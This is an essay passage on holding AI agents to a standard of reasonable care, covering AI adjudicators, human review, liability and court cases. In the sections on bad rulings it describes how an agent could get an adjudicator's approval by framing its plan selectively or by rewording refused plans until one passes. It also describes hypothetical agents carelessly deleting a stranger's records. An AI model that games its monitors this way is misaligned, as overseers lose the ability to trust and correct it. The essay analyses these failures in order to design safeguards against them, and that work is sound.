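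For an AI adjudicator, a search warrant may be a better comparison than a trial, because the judge decides before the police search and hears only from them. American courts have had to decide when such one-sided rulings are acceptable. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the Supreme Court held invalid a warrant signed by the state's attorney general, who was running the murder investigation himself. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), it rejected a system that paid a justice of the peace five dollars for each warrant he issued and nothing for each one he refused. A developer that trained its adjudicator partly on how many tasks the whole system finished would give it a similar incentive to approve requests.

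### Three ways to get a bad ruling

If the agent and the adjudicator are copies of one model, they will tend to miss the same things. Suppose the agent overlooks someone else's data in 10 of every 100 risky deletions. An adjudicator that erred as often, but independently, would catch nine of those ten. A copy of the agent's model, reading the same folder names in the same way, might catch only two. Anthropic's constitution similarly says that copies of Claude with the same weights make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes compound.

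Using a model from another developer should help, and the large differences in Rizner's experiment suggest that it would add variety. Rizner recommends checking high-stakes advice on several systems. But models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so their errors won't be fully independent. A developer could measure the overlap by planting known dangers in test folders and counting how many both models miss.

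O'Keefe and colleagues raise a similar problem about human judges. If one trial judge could change how every law-following agent reads the law, that judge's mistakes and idiosyncratic views would spread to all of the agents. They suggest having three judges, drawn at random from around the country, hear such disputes first. A developer could likewise draw three adjudicators at random from a larger pool of models. This would also make it harder for an agent to learn which arguments any one of them tends to accept.

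The next danger is that the agent describes its plan selectively. It could describe the same plan as "delete 6,000 stale internal folders" or as "delete 6,000 folders, one of which appears to belong to another business", and the adjudicator may approve the first description and refuse the second. The agent could leave out the other business without being dishonest, because it may not have noticed the name.

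American lawyers who appear before a judge without the other side present have to disclose all material facts, including those that hurt their client. An agent could have the same duty, but the duty would only cover what the agent knows. It is safer to give the adjudicator the list of folders and let it look inside them.

A developer could also assign another model to argue for whoever might lose data. This advocate would search the folders for signs of outside ownership and report the most serious ones to the adjudicator. There is some evidence that such opposition helps. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), pairs of models argued for different answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one, while human judges did so 88% and 60% of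 the time. Those questions had answers in the text, so the result is more relevant to finding facts about the folders than to deciding what care they require. An advocate may also exaggerate, and if it objects to every deletion, its objections won't help the adjudicator tell which deletions are risky.

Finally, an agent that gets an unwelcome ruling can ask again. If the adjudicator wrongly approves a plan 20% of the time, and each attempt is independent, five attempts give

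$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

as the chance of at least one approval. Models often repeat themselves when they get an identical question, so asking again word for word may gain less than this. Rewording the facts each time would probably gain more.

A party who loses a final judgment in court can appeal, but generally can't bring the same claim again before a friendlier judge. The equivalent for an AI adjudicator is to store each ruling with the plan it concerned and let the agent return only if something has changed, such as a reply from the other business. Any second adjudicator should see the first ruling and the reasons for it. A log of refused requests would be especially useful to a human reviewer, since five versions of one plan in ten minutes suggest that the agent is rewording the plan until it gets approval.

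### Which rulings should go to a person?

An AI adjudicator should be able to decline to rule, most obviously when models from different developers disagree, when no stored case is similar, or when a mistake would permanently harm an outsider. Posner would also want a person to decide the toss-ups in court: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Whether a company can afford human review depends on the share of cases referred to people. Suppose its agents submit 10,000 plans a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each referral. If the adjudicator refers 1% of the plans, the reviews take about 17 hours a day, which is work for two employees. If it refers 10%, the company needs about 21 employees, and will be tempted to hire only two and have them spend less time on each review.

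The reviewer can open the folder, phone the business and take responsibility by name, as Arkin's operators had to. When a case is evenly balanced, she can't tell the right answer any better than the models can. She also works for the company that wants the storage space, so the decision about the other business's records isn't hers to make. The agent can delete the invoices while she waits for the business to call back.

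## What would be lost if courts no longer reviewed these judgments?

Suppose the other business calls back a day too late. An overworked reviewer has already approved the deletion, and the only copy of the business's customer records is gone. The business can sue without the company's permission. If lawmakers let an internal adjudicator's approval settle the matter, the business would lose that right. The sceptic's claims about authority and development are about what else would be lost.

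### The injured person's day in court

The agent valued the deleted records at $50,000 without information about whose they were. In court, the business's owner may be able to show that the deletion caused her to miss a tax deadline and lose her two biggest customers. A model assigned to argue for outsiders before the deletion could not have raised these losses, because nobody had yet asked her.

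The business can also check the company's account. Before an American trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. The business might learn from the company's log that the adjudicator refused the plan four times and approved the fifth version. The business has a strong reason to look for such evidence, which the company has little reason to publish.

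People who decide a court case could one day be defendants themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility and argue that people who judge others in a democracy should be open to the same kind of judgment. A juror then knows that she could have been the one on trial, which makes the verdict a form of self-rule. They think this is among the best reasons to keep the criminal jury, although it was not the reason juries began. It would still apply if machines became better judges than people. They write that a legal system will be ready for robot jurors "when it incorporates robo-defendants".

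Role-reversibility suits an ordinary road accident. A juror who drives home after the trial has to live with the standard she helped to apply. If it is too strict, she may fall short of it herself, and if it is too lax, other drivers may hit her. Role-reversibility suits the case of the deleted folder less well. Any juror could lose her records, but none will ever have to clear out 6,000 folders in a night. This limit existed long before AI, since jurors who judge towing companies or chemical hauliers are in much the same position.

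Letting people sue AI agents might not be enough either. O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents duties without rights, but some participants at the workshop that Lawfare describes doubted that this could work, because deciding fairly whether an agent had broken a duty might require giving it a lawyer and a right to appeal. Even then, the agent would probably have nothing to lose that compares with a juror's savings.

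Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve differently. Democracy may therefore need role-reversibility only while the judges are human. If one of those ends is even-handedness, for instance, a tester could check an AI judge in a way that isn't possible with a jury, by giving it the same accident twice with the parties' positions swapped and seeing whether it applied the same standard.

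In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible and that no machine could show mercy, even in principle. This is a serious argument about criminal sentences, but it is weaker in a negligence case, where mercy to a careless driver disadvantages the cyclist he hit.

People may also trust human judges more. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI ones. That matters because losing parties have to accept rulings, but attitudes could change as people get used to the technology. The owner's chance to speak and to see the log would be valuable whatever people think of AI, so it supports the authority claim better than trust in human judges does.

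### What about everyone who never sues?

Most injured people never get a court hearing. Localio and colleagues reported in 1991 that reviewers of New York hospital records found 280 patients injured by negligent care, and that eight of them had filed malpractice claims. People who lose a few files probably sue even less often.

A careful agent can help people who would never have sued. Suppose careless agents would destroy the records of 1,000 outsiders a year, and 2% of them would sue and win. Courts would compensate 20 people and leave 980 with nothing. If careful agents prevented nine in ten of these losses, there would be at most 100 uncompensated victims, even if none of them could sue. Care can also prevent losses that a court can't repair by awarding money, such as the loss of a family's photographs.

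This argument supports using careful agents but does little to justify closing the courts to the remaining 100. If a fifth of the losses still happened, the company might keep saying that its agents prevented nine in ten, and few outsiders could check without lawsuits. Preventing most losses also doesn't give the company the right to decide how much risk other people should bear. Careful agents would leave courts with fewer claims, so continuing to allow those claims would cost less than it does now.

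### Fewer disputes, fewer rulings

The development claim is about people outside the courtroom. After *Goodman*, anyone forecasting the result of John Pokora's lawsuit from past rulings would have told him to give up, because he had not got out of his truck to look. The forecast would have been right about both the trial judge and the court of appeals. Pokora took his case to the Supreme Court anyway, and it limited the *Goodman* rule, which would have lasted longer if he had followed the advice.

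AI advisers could discourage many such cases, because they can give everyone the same accurate forecast for almost nothing. They could also settle disputes before a court rules. An agent that handles complaints might offer the owner of the lost records a fair sum within an hour. She might gladly accept, but the next company would learn nothing from the settlement.

Settlements already end some cases before a court decides what care was required. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had caused her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what care the company should have taken.

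Suppose people now file 1,000 lawsuits a year over lost data, and one in a hundred ends in a published appeal ruling. If agents prevented or settled 95% of these disputes, courts would publish one ruling every two years instead of ten a year. Most of the missing rulings would have repeated settled law, but a few would have changed it, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. The remaining cases would also be unrepresentative, since most would involve freak accidents or people who refused to settle.

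An agent can keep some of the standard up to date without new rulings. If the price of a backup falls from $200 to $2, the agent can redo its calculation and start making backups it used to skip. But it can't work out from prices whether lost data counts as damaged property, or whether a company owes a duty to a stranger whose files ended up in its storage. Courts and legislatures have to answer those questions, so a shortage of cases would do the most damage to that part of the standard.

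### Is there value in breaking the law?

Legal scholars have made a similar argument about perfect enforcement, meaning technology that catches every breach of a law or makes breaches impossible. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, distinguishes surveillance, such as a speed camera, from what he calls technoregulation, such as a speed bump or software that keeps drones away from airports. A driver can contest a fine from a speed camera, and in Custers's example a court cancels the fine because the driver's wife was in the passenger seat and her waters had just broken. If the car had been unable to exceed the limit, he would have had no fine to contest, and a judge would have had no reason to consider the exception.

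Custers compares legal change to evolution. Natural selection acts on genetic variation, and he thinks that disobedience, patchy enforcement and judges' discretion supply similar variation in law. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. He argues that under perfect enforcement, officials could miss the signs that a rule is no longer fair. He admits that most deviations from the law, like most mutations, are not good, and that evolution does not always mean improvement.

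In *The Value of Breaking the Law*, the security writer Schneier quotes examples from an essay by the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. Washington and Colorado legalised marijuana after many people had used it illegally. If the police had caught every offender since the 1850s, few voters would have known anyone who had broken these laws harmlessly, and reform would have been much less likely.

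People also dislike perfect enforcement of laws they support. Lawfare gives the example of Zurich, which scrapped a speed camera after the camera issued millions in fines. The same report warns that automatic compliance could give force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues, citing Custers, accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve.

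These are strong arguments against designing an agent to obey every legal rule, but they do not justify carelessness. Someone who smokes marijuana at home can show the neighbours that the ban is unnecessary, but an agent that carelessly destroys a stranger's records does not show that the duty of care is unnecessary. The standard of care also already allows exceptions, since a jury may well think it reasonable to drive a little faster with a woman in labour in the car.

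The danger is that agents would perfectly enforce what is only an estimate of reasonable care. Suppose a popular model holds every unfamiliar folder for sixty days before deleting it, when ten would be enough. No one would be hurt, so no one would sue, and no court would ever rule that ten days was enough. The useful kind of variation is in how people take care, as when some tug owners bought radios and others did not. Companies could preserve it by trying different holding periods on files they have backed up elsewhere and publishing the results.

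Guenther adds in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that if governments use AI to perfect both their laws and people's compliance with them, regulating AI will come to depend on AI too. A mistake in the models about what care requires could then affect the rules, the agents and the inspections at once.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

If 10,000 office workers each had a 1% chance of believing the earlier theory that files untouched for three years are abandoned property, about 100 of them would act on it. If 10,000 companies all used one model that had a 1% chance of applying the theory, there would be a 99% chance that none acted on it and a 1% chance that all did. The average is 100 in both cases, but in the second, a single misreading could delete records at every company before anyone complained.

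One advantage of shared errors is that once somebody finds the mistake, the developer can correct every copy, whereas nobody could track down the 100 office workers. How much this helps depends on whether the damage can be undone and how quickly someone complains.

A court could cause the same problem. A ruling by one federal trial judge does not bind other trial judges, who can disagree until a higher court settles the matter. But if developers updated every law-following agent to match each new ruling, one judge's reading would govern agents across the country almost immediately. O'Keefe and colleagues, who raised this problem, expect pressure on judges to grow as agents do more important work.

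The proposed panel of three randomly chosen trial judges has a partial precedent. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels because those cases require "an unusual degree of public acceptance". Random selection would also stop companies or their opponents from choosing a friendly courthouse.

If each judge independently had a 20% chance of misreading the law, the chance that at least two out of three did so would be

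$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 \approx 10\%$$

A panel would therefore halve the risk in this example, but it would help much less if the judges shared the same misconception. A panel also fits negligence imperfectly because the judges would interpret state law in most of these cases, often making an Erie guess about a state that none of them came from, and because a jury would usually decide whether a particular deletion was careless.

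If a court decides that agents should have taken more care, developers can usually adopt the precaution everywhere at once, because an unnecessary backup does little harm. But they should wait to apply a ruling that allows less care until an appeal court or several other judges agree with it.

### How could courts keep correcting agents?

Courts can influence AI agents by making the people behind them pay damages. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. The New York law firm Wilk Auslander finds that courts have consistently held the organisation that deployed the system responsible. Experts consulted for Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) considered the developer the most obvious target for a lawsuit when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, but said that victims might also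 sue the company that deployed the agent or the company whose systems it breached. These defendants could then sue each other, much as a shop that sold a faulty product might sue its manufacturer.

When someone sues a company for its own carelessness, the court may not examine what the agent did. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that such cases focus on how people designed, selected, deployed and monitored the system. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists duties that injured people have alleged, such as testing a system for its particular use and ensuring meaningful human oversight. It notes that courts still have to decide whether those duties exist. A jury might find that a company tested and supervised its agent properly without deciding whether deleting the folder was careless.

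A company could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent would do. Abungu (2026) calls this a difficult problem for negligence law, which normally holds people responsible only for foreseeable injuries. The argument should be weaker when the harm is a familiar kind. The company may not have known which folder its agent would misjudge, but it could easily foresee that an agent deleting thousands of folders might destroy somebody else's data.

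A version of *respondeat superior* for AI agents would avoid much of this difficulty. Under that doctrine, employers have to pay for their employees' negligence at work even if they hired and supervised them carefully. Some of the scholars at the workshop thought this approach could give companies adequate incentives to control their agents. A court would have to decide whether the agent itself had been negligent, so other agents could learn something about care from its ruling.

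Other participants doubted that liability would change much, because insurers often pay the damages. Insurance encourages care only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones or help them reduce the risk. Lawfare's report says this seems not to have worked well in cybersecurity. Liability is weaker still when a government uses the agent. Immunity rules protect many officials from lawsuits, and when victims win, taxpayers usually pay. Few participants disputed that fear of liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials, which makes careful design beforehand more important in government.

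A court can judge an agent's decision only if the agent leaves a record of it. The log should include what the agent saw, which precautions it considered, its estimate of the danger and any ruling by an adjudicator. The agent should record these before anyone knows the outcome, so that a jury can at least try to avoid hindsight bias. The company should keep the log for as long as people can still sue, which in many American states is two or three years for an injury claim.

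After a judgment, somebody has to change the agent's behaviour, and a bare verdict of "negligent" gives a developer very little guidance on what to change. The agent's mistake could have been failing to notice the name on the folder, misjudging what the records were worth, or deleting them without waiting for a reply. American judges can ask jurors to answer specific written questions, and they should do so in these cases. The developer could then add the case to its collection of examples, retrain the model or revise its instructions, and test it on variations of the facts. Testing variations matters because a model corrected after one expensive mistake may start backing up everything.

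Courts often decide cases years after the events, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. By then the model that deleted the folder may be out of service. The developer can still give the facts to its current models and check whether they would repeat the mistake. However, a judgment binds only the parties, so other developers are free to ignore it. A regulator could require them to test their models on the same facts.

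Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, treats medical products as a model of how regulation and lawsuits inform each other. The paper is about products liability, the law on injuries from defective products, but this feedback would be just as useful in negligence cases.

### How should a court judge the AI itself?

If courts do examine the agent's conduct, they will need something to compare it with. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks that comparing AI with reasonable people would demand too little of it, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI systems is often impossible because there are too few of them. He would therefore use the combined injury rate mentioned earlier. For driving, an AI system would be negligent if

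$$r > \frac{I_h + I_a}{M_h + M_a}$$

Here *r* is the system's own number of injuries per mile, *I<sub>h</sub>* and *I<sub>a</sub>* are the injuries that human and AI drivers cause, and *M<sub>h</sub>* and *M<sub>a</sub>* are the miles they drive.

Suppose people drive 900 million miles and cause 900 injuries, and AI systems drive 100 million miles and cause 50. The combined rate is 0.95 injuries per million miles, and a system with a rate of 0.7 passes. Later, AI systems drive 900 million miles and people drive 100 million. If neither group's rate has changed, the combined rate falls to 0.55, and the system with a rate of 0.7 is negligent. Diamantis considers it an advantage that the standard becomes more demanding as AI systems improve and spread. He also argues that it would encourage companies to release all the systems that make people safer overall, and only those.

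That last claim depends on which drivers the system replaces. A system with a rate of 0.7 makes the roads safer if it replaces drunk drivers, but more dangerous if it replaces careful ones with a rate of 0.3. The test also needs a lot of data. A new system that is twice as safe as human drivers, with a true rate of 0.5, has about a 39% chance of causing at least one injury in its first million miles. A single injury would put its recorded rate at 1, and it would fail the test.

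The greater problem is that what happened in the injured person's own accident hardly affects the outcome. A cyclist loses her case if a system with an excellent record drives straight into her in broad daylight, because the system passes the test. A system with a poor record fails even if it hits someone who jumps out from behind a van and no driver could have stopped. Other developers also wouldn't learn from the result what to change.

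*How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions. As the workshop report describes it, a court would examine both the AI's conduct and its developer's. The more reasonably the AI behaved, the less care the court would demand of the developer.

In the folder case, the court would first judge the deletion. Checking 6,000 folder names for signs of another owner would take a person all day but takes an agent seconds, so an agent that overlooked a plainly visible name behaved badly. The court would then expect the developer to show that it had been very careful. If the name were a misleading abbreviation that any system might have missed, the court would ask less of the developer.

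Courts have more reason to consider this test, because it addresses what happened to the person who sued and can produce reasons that other developers can use. Its weakness is that "reasonable algorithm" is as undefined as "reasonable person", and jurors know much less about algorithms than about people. Injury rates could help jurors as evidence of what a good system can do, without deciding the case.

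### Has any court judged an agent's care?

By late 2026 no court appears to have decided whether an autonomous AI agent itself met the standard of reasonable care, though courts and tribunals have dealt with related questions.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal came close to reviewing an AI agent's judgment about care. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after he had flown. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. The case did not test an AI agent's judgment about care, because the tribunal was judging the airline's care and the chatbot had only answered questions.

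On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about an AI agent that acted for its users. According to a summary for business owners by Enterprise DNA (2026), the court held that an agent is a "tool, not a person" under the federal anti-hacking law. The court interpreted one statute, and the case did not involve a negligence claim, so another court could still compare an agent's conduct with a careful person's.

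PYMNTS, a business news site, describes two lawsuits that could bring courts closer to deciding how a careful AI agent would have behaved, though neither requires them to decide it. In one, a court let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday on the theory that its AI screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. In the other, Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI, alleging defective design or inadequate safeguards and warnings.

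Regulators have acted on what autonomous systems did; California's regulator, for example, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. That decision covered where the cars could operate, but it left open whether any of the three cars in the construction zone had driven negligently. A jury hearing a claim about one of them would have to decide that for itself.
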